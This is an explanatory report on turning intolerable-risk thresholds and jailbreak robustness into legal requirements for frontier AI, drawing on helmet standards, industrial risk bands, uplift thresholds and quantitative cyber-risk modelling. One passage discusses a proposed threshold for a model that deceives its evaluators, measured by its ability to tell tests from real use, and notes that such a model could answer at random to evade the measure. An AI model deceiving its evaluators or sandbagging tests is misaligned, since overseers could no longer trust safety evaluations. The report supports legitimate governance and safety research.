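# How feasible are intolerable-risk thresholds and jailbreak robustness as legal requirements for AI?

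## Legal requirements, technical standards and what "feasible" means

Intolerable-risk thresholds and jailbreak robustness are two requirements that lawmakers want to place on the most capable AI systems. An intolerable-risk threshold is the point beyond which a risk is too great to accept unless someone reduces it. Jailbreak robustness is how well an AI system's safeguards hold when people try to get past them. A law can easily state either requirement in a sentence, but before a company can comply or a court can enforce it, someone has to specify which risks count, how hard attackers may try, how to measure the outcome and what result is a pass. People outside parliaments write most of these details, and they are often the first to find out whether anyone could meet the requirement.

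### Who writes the detail

Legislatures seldom put engineering detail into statutes. In European product safety law, they set a required result, called an essential requirement, and leave others to work out how manufacturers can show that their products achieve it. The EU used the same method in its AI Act of 2024. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, point to the duty to design AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively", a word the legislators did not explain further.

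The most formal way to fill such a gap is a technical standard, an agreed document on how to build, test or manage a product or process. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) uses the definition from ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, under which a document is a standard only if its drafters reached consensus on it and a recognised body approved it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, work. The European Commission sends them a request that names the legal provisions that need supporting standards and sets target dates. A technical committee of national delegates writes a draft, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex maps the draft to the provisions of the law, Commission-appointed consultants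 check the mapping, and the national standards bodies vote.

A standard takes legal effect when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it complies with the law it supports. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but then has to prove by its own means that the product is good enough. The Commission can also write the detailed requirements itself, in documents called common specifications. Pouget and Zuhdi describe one for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV, in which the Commission set the number of experiments, who should administer the test, what to record and which scores count as a pass.

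A code of practice is a document of agreed methods for meeting a legal duty, less formal than a standard and quicker to write. Regulators, or experts they appoint, usually draft it with the companies that will have to follow it. In guidance, which is looser still, an authority explains how it reads the law or what it regards as good practice. For example, Commission staff and a group of experts wrote the European Commission's *PPE Regulation Guidelines* (2023), a manual on the law of personal protective equipment. Guidance can have a large effect in practice. American law forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but Congress did not define a disparity. Federal agencies defined it in 1978, in guidelines they wrote for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests. Employers who use AI to screen applicants still work under those guidelines, as Just Security's *The Handover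 of AI Standard-Setting* recounts.

If no public body specifies what a legal requirement means in practice, the company decides for itself. When something goes wrong, courts and regulators have little to judge the company by except its own record of that interpretation. Just Security's example of the danger is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration used an algorithm to flag suspected fraud, with no published standard for an acceptable error rate, and wrongly accused about 26,000 families.

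### From duty to drop test: the bicycle helmet

Bicycle helmets are a good example because the steps from legal duty to test are few and public. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/425* (2016), which governs protective equipment, requires a helmet to be "sufficiently shock-absorbent to prevent injury", at least for impacts that padding can absorb without making the helmet too bulky or heavy to wear. Nobody can test for "sufficiently" until it has a value, which comes from the harmonised standard EN 1078, CEN's *Helmets for pedal cyclists and for users of skateboards and roller skates* (2012). The Commission cited the standard under this regulation in March 2018.

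EN 1078 expresses the duty as a drop test. A laboratory straps the helmet to a dummy head containing accelerometers and drops it onto an anvil. *Advanced Cycle Helmet Testing Protocols* (Martin, StClair and colleagues, 2018) gives the drop heights as 1.50 metres onto a flat anvil and 1.06 metres onto a kerbstone-shaped one. A body that falls from height h lands at a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the impact speeds are about 5.42 and 4.57 metres per second. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV puts them at roughly 20 and 17 kilometres an hour. The helmet passes if the head's peak acceleration does not exceed 250 times g.

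Any competent laboratory can run this test and get an answer, because the committee made decisions that the legislators had left open. It used peak acceleration as a proxy for injury and set the limit well above the level at which injury begins. On a 1980 scale that Martin and colleagues use, peaks above 100 g are associated with injuries of at least moderate severity, and peaks above 250 g with critical ones. A helmet that lets through 240 g therefore passes, although the duty was to prevent injury. Other committees have chosen different limits. *Helmet Standards Summary*, from the American helmet safety institute BHSI, lists 300, 275, 250 and 200 g.

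A harder test is not always practical either. Martin and colleagues dropped fifteen helmets of a single model from heights of up to three metres. They reported poor repeatability on the kerbstone anvil from 2.5 metres upwards because the results varied so much. Such results are a bad basis for a pass mark, since the same model might pass one test and fail the next.

CEN is now revising the standard and plans to publish the new edition in March 2027. The 2023 draft, *Helmets for cyclists*, keeps the limit of 250 g and adds that the head may turn no faster than 35 radians per second in an oblique impact at 6.5 metres per second. It contains no requirement on ventilation because, according to its introduction, there was no recognised standard method for measuring how well a helmet ventilates. The introduction only urges manufacturers to encourage a flow of air over the head.

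International committees follow a similar written rule. The 2018 ISO/IEC drafting rules allow a requirement only if someone can verify it objectively, and they forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong", the kind of phrase used in the helmet law. They also forbid requirements on a product's reliability or lifetime if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee does not count as a substitute.

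So a drafter who cannot write the test has learned something about the requirement: the property may have no agreed unit of measurement, the phrase may cover several properties that need different tests, or the pass mark may depend on a value judgement that no engineer has the standing to make. Legislators can argue over a bill's wording for a long time without discovering these problems.

### The two requirements

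Both requirements concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, and this complicates drafting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, argues that any threshold written into law must be open to later change. For instance, a cut-off that depends on the recent pace of progress could leave very few systems in scope after a slowdown.

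Governments and AI companies took up the idea of an intolerable-risk threshold at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The idea appeals to lawmakers because they can forbid the worst cases, such as a model that would help a novice make a biological weapon, and leave the rest of the industry alone. They can also act before a catastrophe, while a ban can still help prevent it. There is a precedent in medical devices and machinery, whose makers routinely sort risks into those they may accept and those they must reduce, but AI developers tend to set their limits differently. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established risk management standards typically base such limits on explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable, whereas AI developers mostly use limits on what a model can do.

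Jailbreak robustness concerns a model's safeguards, which are measures that stop people from using it for harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, limiting who has access, and monitoring use. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A lawmaker can require safeguards to resist jailbreaks without forbidding a capability that doctors or security engineers may need. The requirement also sounds like something a laboratory could test, as it tests whether a helmet withstands impact, but attackers study the safeguards and look for weak spots. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which deals with robustness in the AI Act more generally, recommends asking what must be robust and against what, but the range of possible jailbreaks has no obvious limit.

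The two requirements depend on each other. A developer whose model could do severe harm will usually argue that its safeguards keep the risk tolerable, and the strength of that argument depends on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

### Four tests of feasibility

"Feasible" could mean several things, and people who dispute whether a rule is feasible often have different ones in mind. Four questions separate them.

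*Can the requirement be defined so that two assessors agree?* Two competent people who independently apply the same text to the same model should reach the same verdict. "Not above 250 g" meets this test, but "sufficiently shock-absorbent" does not. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the tolerable error rate depends on the use, so a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They conclude that general AI standards should supply the methods and sector standards should set the pass marks. That division is harder to apply to a frontier model, which serves many sectors at once.

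A clearly defined requirement is useful only if someone can find out whether a given system satisfies it. A legislator could forbid any model with more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a thousand deaths. Assessors would agree on what the rule meant but might have no way to estimate the probability. Even simpler quantities are hard to measure, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Bisconti and Galisai propose checking whether the measured property stays stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way, rather than expecting identical outputs. Laboratories would then report a confidence interval and the variance between runs.

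*Can a developer meet it without too much expense or loss of usefulness?* The helmet law requires manufacturers to take account of the state of the art and of technical and economic considerations, and the duty stops where more padding would make the helmet unusable. Similarly, an AI model that refuses every request is immune to jailbreaks but useless, so drafters have to weigh robustness against the number of harmless requests that safeguards block. Testing also costs money. Models change often, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that repeating a full evaluation after each change may be prohibitively expensive. How much expense and lost usefulness to accept is a political question, but drafters can at least state how much of each a requirement would involve.

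A regulator must be able to judge compliance against something other than the provider's own choices, as Just Security argues. A helmet laboratory can buy its samples in a shop, but a frontier model usually sits on its developer's computers. The developer decides how much access testers get and may alter the system the week after they leave. For AI in general, Bisconti and Galisai propose that companies supply a test environment in which third parties can rerun the evaluations, and keep logs that investigators can use to reconstruct events.

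A requirement may do well on one question and badly on another. Helmet ventilation, for example, is easy to understand, but the drafters dropped it because they had no way to measure it. A requirement can also do well on all four questions and achieve little. A duty to publish a safety policy is clear, cheap and simple to check, but a company can fulfil it with a poor policy. Drafters tend to fall back on such duties when they find performance too hard to specify. Pouget and Zuhdi observe that many AI standards focus on governance processes and stay vague on technical specifications, because rigorous methods for verifying machine-learning systems are still evolving.

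### Why drafts fail

The drafting test has a serious limit, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a draft failed because the requirement is bad, the science is immature, or the committee did not want to agree. When a full international standard is out of reach, ISO and IEC can issue a lesser document, a Technical Specification, and their rules list the possible reasons separately: too little support, doubt about consensus, or a subject still under technical development.

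There is good evidence that standards committees fail because of how they work and who takes part. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as a case study. They report that an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months and that newcomers to a committee reopened questions it had nearly settled. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to work on standards 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Fairness is a more contested idea than resistance to jailbreaks, so the findings may not fully apply to jailbreak standards, but the procedures and many of the participants would be the same. Just Security adds that industry members of these groups benefit from keeping specifications loose.

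Pouget and Zuhdi found that the standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they thought they had neither the expertise nor the authority. Consumer and civil rights organisations agreed with them. This reluctance does not rule out a threshold, but a legislature or a government would have to choose it.

The best way to tell the causes apart is to look at exactly what the drafters could not write and whether they managed it later. For example, the 2012 edition of the helmet standard EN 1078 set no limit on rotation. The draft revision does, and it relies on a separate new standard for measuring rotation in an impact. The missing limit did not mean that a rotation requirement was impossible, but manufacturers in 2012 had no agreed test to pass.

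## What an intolerable-risk threshold is

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made voluntary commitments about the most serious risks of their models. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company has to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must also explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

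The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU declared a similar aim. Their statement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), used the word "severe" rather than "intolerable". They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. One of their examples was a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on the level at which risks become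 severe. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement.

The commitments let a company define its thresholds in several ways, such as by a model's capabilities or by an estimate of risk. Adding a filter around a model can bring the estimated risk back under a limit, but it doesn't change what the model itself can do. Crossing a capability threshold is therefore only a reason to add safeguards, and the company needs some other way to decide whether those safeguards are good enough. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds in this weaker sense, as points at which a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards.

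### Tolerability bands in other industries

Safety regulators have used such limits for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published the first version of its document on the tolerability of nuclear risk in February 1988. HSE explained that many people were worried about nuclear power and other industrial risks and ought to have an accurate account of them. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the 1992 version defined three regions of risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry.

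In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce it. In the middle region, an operator may run the risk only after reducing it until the cost of further measures would be grossly out of proportion to their benefit. Regulators call this level "as low as reasonably practicable". In the bottom region, the risk is broadly acceptable and the operator does not have to reduce it further. Risktec, a safety consultancy, gives the boundaries that hazardous industries generally use, as one person's chance of dying in a year. The top region begins at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The bottom region is below 1 in a million for both groups.

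American aviation uses a failure rate as a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the rule that failures serious enough to prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, this is about 3 in a million per year.

HSE based the workers' limit on experience, setting it near the risk that high-risk groups already faced. AI has no comparable record of the disasters the Seoul signatories had in mind. The bands are also hard to apply well, even in the industries that have used them longest. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how engineers use them, and other critics have called "reasonably practicable" vague.

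### Four kinds of threshold

A *risk threshold* applies the industrial idea directly to AI, as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In an example from Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to do X amount of economic damage "must not increase by more than Y percentage points". They regard this as the most principled kind of limit because it concerns the harm itself. A regulator can state cyber risks and weapons risks in the same units, and so avoid treating one more strictly than the other. The limit also exists before the company has a finished model and a strong motive to call its risk acceptable, and the company remains free to choose its safeguards.

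Risk thresholds are much harder to apply. Methods for estimating risk exist, but there are few past incidents to learn from and the worst events are rare. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company can also exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate, so a regulator may have to make its own.

A *capability threshold* is a limit on what a model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it is "substantially more useful than baseline sources", such as scientific literature and technical manuals, to someone planning to use such a weapon. Evaluators can test for this before release without estimating the number of terrorists. But the harm depends on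 that number, on the terrorists' skill, and on how well society has prepared, so a threshold that ignores these factors may be too strict or too lenient.

A *compute threshold* is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained on "more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations", or basic arithmetic steps, as posing systemic risk. Developers can count these operations and can forecast the total before training starts. But the total is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

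The term *red line* has no single agreed definition. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The paper reproduces several red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in March 2024, including this one: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." A red line avoids arguments about whether safeguards are adequate, but it also rules out capabilities that good safeguards might have made tolerable. The wording can also be vague, and "unduly" leaves as much open to interpretation as "sufficiently" does in the helmet law.

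Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, then rely mainly on the capability threshold to make decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that a government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model's help leads to a biological attack that would otherwise have failed. The largest acceptable increase in an attacker's chance of success is this limit divided by the expected number of attempts per year. If experts expect one attempt every ten years, the model may add 0.1 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. If they expect one attempt a century, it may add 1 percentage point. The capability threshold is therefore only as reliable as the guess about attempts, which is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

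### Putting a number on uplift

The ministers' phrase "meaningfully assist" cannot serve as a limit until someone decides how much help is meaningful. Such help is called uplift, which means how much more a person can do with the model than with other tools. The companies find the limit hard to set, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes setting and evaluating biosafety thresholds as potentially "challenging".

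Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed numerical thresholds. They argue that because data will be scarce and the harms could be devastating, it is better to set cautious thresholds that are "good, not perfect" now and revise them later. They would leave a margin of safety and would ignore safeguards altogether when setting some thresholds, because they think jailbreaks or retraining could defeat virtually all safeguards available in early 2025. They also want people from outside the industry to help set the thresholds, and developers to bear the burden of showing that a model is safe.

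Under their proposal, a model poses an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success at any stage of an attack with one of these weapons by at least 25 percentage points. Some studies instead grade written attack plans for accuracy or completeness, and for these the limit is 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100. If a study compares participants with experts, the limit is halfway from novice to expert, provided this is an improvement of at least 10 points.

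Raman and colleagues chose these figures to fall between two levels. The lower level is an effect that is merely detectable. A large study can detect a very small effect, and if every detectable effect were intolerable, developers would have a reason not to look for any. The upper level is help that brings a non-expert up to expert standard, which they call severe. Their 25 points roughly match a warning level that Anthropic already used. Setting the threshold halfway to expert level leaves a margin, which they consider especially important for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify these models and the developer cannot recall them.

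This is a reasonable way to choose a cautious number, but it does not start from an acceptable amount of harm. In the invented example, with one attempt every ten years, an increase of 25 points would add 2.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack, which is 250 times the government's limit. The two limits would match only if there were about one attempt every 2,500 years. Raman and colleagues want smaller increases to prompt further testing and safeguards, but they consider the risk intolerable only once the increase reaches 25 points.

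Testing each stage separately can also miss a large overall effect. Koessler and colleagues mention five stages of a biological attack, from the idea to the release. An attacker who has a 50% chance at each stage and must succeed at all five has about a 3% chance overall. A model that adds 20 percentage points at every stage stays below the 25-point limit but raises the overall chance to about 17%.

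Uplift can be defined as a test result if the drafters also fix who takes part, which other tools participants may use, what tasks they attempt and how examiners grade the work. The drafters must also settle some statistical points. Suppose a study finds an uplift of 18 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 28. The model passes if the limit applies to the average and fails if it applies to the top of the range. Raman and colleagues mention both options and suggest a larger study when the interval includes the limit.

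It is much less certain what the result means for public safety. A 25-point improvement in a written plan is different from a 25-point increase in the chance of killing people, although the proposal uses the same figure for both. The committee behind the helmet standard could compare its 250 g limit with a scale of head injuries, but drafters of an uplift limit have no comparable scale that links a plan's grade to casualties.

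In another of the Berkeley proposals, Raman and colleagues consider a model intolerable if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators. Since deception is hard to detect directly, they suggest measuring how often the model can distinguish a test from real use. Guessing would give 50%, and they tentatively set the limit at 60%. This limit has a different weakness because, as they acknowledge, a deceptive model could answer at random and stay at 50%.

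### Added risk, total risk and many models

An uplift limit applies to the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this approach for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because a limit on total risk would hold a developer responsible for crimes that had nothing to do with its model. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

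The difficulty is choosing a baseline to compare the model with, such as the internet without any AI, the company's own previous model, or everything that competitors have released. If the baseline moves up with each release, the limit no longer caps the total risk. Suppose an attacker without AI has a 10% chance of success and each new model raises that chance by 20 points. After three models the chance is 70%, although every release stayed under a 25-point limit. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope". They warn in particular against comparing an open-weight model with earlier open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw those either.

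A fixed baseline prevents this drift. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for instance, used the information on the web in about 2023 as its baseline. But once a company has released a dangerous model that nobody can recall, a fixed baseline could forbid a second company to release a similar one, even though it would add almost nothing to what attackers can already do. Lawmakers may still prefer that outcome. Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies could count their competitors' expected releases as part of the baseline, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to do so. A fixed date also suits a legal requirement because two assessors can agree on it and a regulator has to change it openly.

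Limiting the risk from each model does not cap the total risk from all of them. If 50 models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the risks are independent, the combined chance that year is about 1 in 200. The combined risk matters less for nuclear power, because the people most at risk from a plant are those living near it. Companies offer their AI models worldwide, so the same people may be exposed to the risks of every model.

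US rules for rocket launches are a precedent for a combined limit. Regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks of debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. A government could likewise set one ceiling for the combined risk from all frontier models, but it would have to divide the allowance among competing companies and decide how much to reserve for newcomers. It would also have to consider models used together. One might supply detailed knowledge of weapons and another might be good at planning, and Raman and colleagues warn that testing each model alone could understate the danger.

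### What experts agree on

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked experts in government, companies, universities and civil society about 98 statements on AI thresholds. They invited 379 people, and 166 took part. Respondents rated the statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The researchers came from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

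The experts supported something close to the British bands. They agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and one below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), with a duty in between to add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). They wanted different limits for different harms (1.22). Of all the statements, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

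The experts gave much less support to automatic consequences. They agreed that a company should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold (average 1.49), but a strict rule against deploying it averaged 0.00. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable risk estimates. For red lines, which do not depend on such estimates, the experts favoured pausing development and deployment (1.27). A legislator could take this as support for banning certain capabilities, but not for a ban that depends on an estimated probability.

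They agreed most that conflicts of interest were an obstacle (1.54), followed by the worry that companies would play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44). They also agreed that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23) and the limitations of model evaluations (1.21) were problems. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they are.

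In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries had similar problems when they tried to name the limits. They met in a closed session on red lines at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law held that year in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists seven areas from the discussions, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, manipulation and the use of AI in criminal sentencing. The individual red lines had notable support but not full consensus.

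Several proposals would be hard to turn into tests. Participants could not easily say what counts as "material" manipulation, or how to prove that an AI system caused a particular psychological harm. Because AI systems already help improve other AI systems, participants thought any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. One proposed red line would forbid answers that "can assist" malicious people in developing weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, this would cover a good deal of ordinary chemistry and biology, because it does not distinguish detectable help from substantial help, as Raman and colleagues do.

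Many participants feared that red lines would be symbolic without technical ways to verify compliance. They also expected rivalry between the United States and China to obstruct new treaties, so several preferred to base red lines for weapons on the existing biological, chemical and nuclear conventions. Those conventions could settle which purposes are forbidden, but drafters would still have to decide how much help from a model is too much.

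### Who may call a risk intolerable

The Seoul commitments leave this decision to the companies. The experts in the 2024 survey disagreed with letting companies decide more strongly than with any other statement (−1.43). They also disagreed, though less strongly, with letting governments decide alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. They note that companies currently make these judgements implicitly whenever they decide to release a model.

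More technical expertise would not settle where to set the threshold. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. The higher limit comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances, and the lower one from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. These rules cover different hazards, but they also reflect different judgements about what people should have to accept. Standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to make such judgements about fundamental rights, and a committee of AI engineers would be no more entitled to make them about mass deaths.

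HSE, which offers one model for how a public body can do this, put its criteria out for public comment and received more than 150 responses before issuing the final version. A government that did the same for AI would need information from companies about their models and from its own intelligence services about possible attackers, and it could not publish all of that information. Countries may also reach different answers because, as Raman and colleagues point out, damage that a rich country could repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. A legislature answers only to its own voters, but a pathogen made with the help of an AI model could spread to countries that never agreed to the risk.

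## Estimating AI risk well enough to compare it with a threshold

A numerical limit, such as the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance in the earlier example, is useful only if someone can estimate the corresponding probability for a particular model. The estimate can be very rough if the model's risk is a thousand times below the limit, but if the risk is close to the limit, the estimate has to be accurate enough to show which side it is on.

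### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened. They break the disaster into smaller failures, estimate how often each one occurs and combine the numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use the two main tools, fault trees and event trees, on a large scale, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper came out of a workshop with 22 experts.

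An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with one failure and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

In a hypothetical reactor, a cooling pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting in a given year. The backup cooling has two pumps, and it fails if both pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. Each pump fails 5% of the time, so both fail together 0.25% of the time. The power supply fails 0.75% of the time. The fault tree therefore gives the backup cooling a failure rate of about 1%, and the event tree gives a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a burst pipe with no cooling. Engineers can estimate this risk without waiting for the accident to happen because they can test pumps and power supplies separately.

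The total includes only the failures that someone put on the tree. An engineer who forgot the power supply would get a risk estimate about four times too low, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. The method therefore works best when people can list the possible failures in advance, as they largely can for a machine with known parts. The workshop paper describes AI systems as a poor fit because they operate in open-ended settings, their reasoning is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. Misuse makes the problem worse, since attackers look for routes that nobody has listed.

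*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) has assessors work through a catalogue of a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how these could lead to harm and place each risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability. The catalogue should reduce omissions, but assessors still rely on subjective judgement, and the paper acknowledges that decision-makers may find it hard to tell how reliable the predictions are. Broad bands are also of little use for deciding whether a risk close to the threshold exceeds it.

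### From attack scenarios to yearly damage

The most detailed attempt to produce actual numbers comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the harm from a type of attack as a product:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

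The method is to estimate each quantity first without AI and then with it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks and measures the harm in dollars.

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The methodology paper's lists allow 560 combinations. The researchers dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and near-duplicates. They kept nine, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

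The next step is to estimate the baseline, which is the harm without useful help from AI. One scenario concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people who steal and encrypt small businesses' files and demand payment. The researchers assumed 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million of damage a year. The 6.4% is itself calculated by multiplying the chances of getting through each step of an attack, such as breaking in, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines.

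Even the baseline depends on poor data, since victims often hide attacks and criminals do not publish their failures. The researchers found that security firms' figures for the average ransom payment ranged from about $550,000 to $2.73 million. In one check of their work, they gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, including three they had deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three.

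### How experts turn test scores into probabilities

Murray and colleagues then need to know how much a given AI model changes each number. There is little direct evidence, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what models can do. They show experts a task and ask how likely an attacker would be to succeed with help from a model that can reliably solve that task but none harder. Repeating the question for harder tasks gives a rough conversion from benchmark scores to probabilities.

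*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour workshop in which experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in making and deploying malware. The workshop used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took on each one. Starting from a baseline of 25% without AI, the experts estimated a 30 to 35% chance with the models available at the time and 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

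The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed. One puzzle had taken the fastest human team about four hours. For a model able to solve it, three experts in the first group gave final estimates of 55 to 60%, while two in the second said 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about real malware operations, which involve many connected problems. Only these five people's estimates counted, so the exact figures mean little, but the disagreement is informative. Both groups had the same information about the model, and Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not help. They would prefer tests closer to the real activity, such as studies that compare people working with and without AI.

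In the larger cyber study, which gave experts more time, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. After a group discussion, they made all the estimates again. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each person, and the process can take weeks or months, so the researchers used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds.

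The researchers also ran the AI's imaginary experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The two groups' probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average, but the AI's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined the estimates into total risk, the increase in risk was far larger with the humans' estimates, in places more than ten times as large.

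### The size of the range

The last step is to combine the estimates by simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from one expert's range and multiplies the values together. It does this 100,000 times, choosing among the experts at random, so the spread of results reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. The table gives Murray and colleagues' results for the ransomware scenario, based on the imaginary experts' estimates. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a tenth of the results lie outside it.

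| Quantity | With the best AI as of October 2025 | With AI that solves all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 4 to 58 (most likely 12) | 5 to 64 (most likely 18) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 to 588 (most likely 215) | 72 to 712 (most likely 250) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.4% to 15% (most likely 1.6%) | 1.3% to 18% (most likely 4.4%) |
| Total yearly damage | $8.8 million to $1.7 billion (most likely $103 million) | $30 million to $2.9 billion (most likely $196 million) |

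For the AI of October 2025, the top of the damage range is about 200 times the bottom. A limit of $500 million a year would fall inside that range, so whether the AI exceeded it would depend on which point of the range was compared with the limit, as with an uplift study. The most likely value is near the $102 million baseline, but the two are not directly comparable because the baseline comes from simple multiplication, without simulation.

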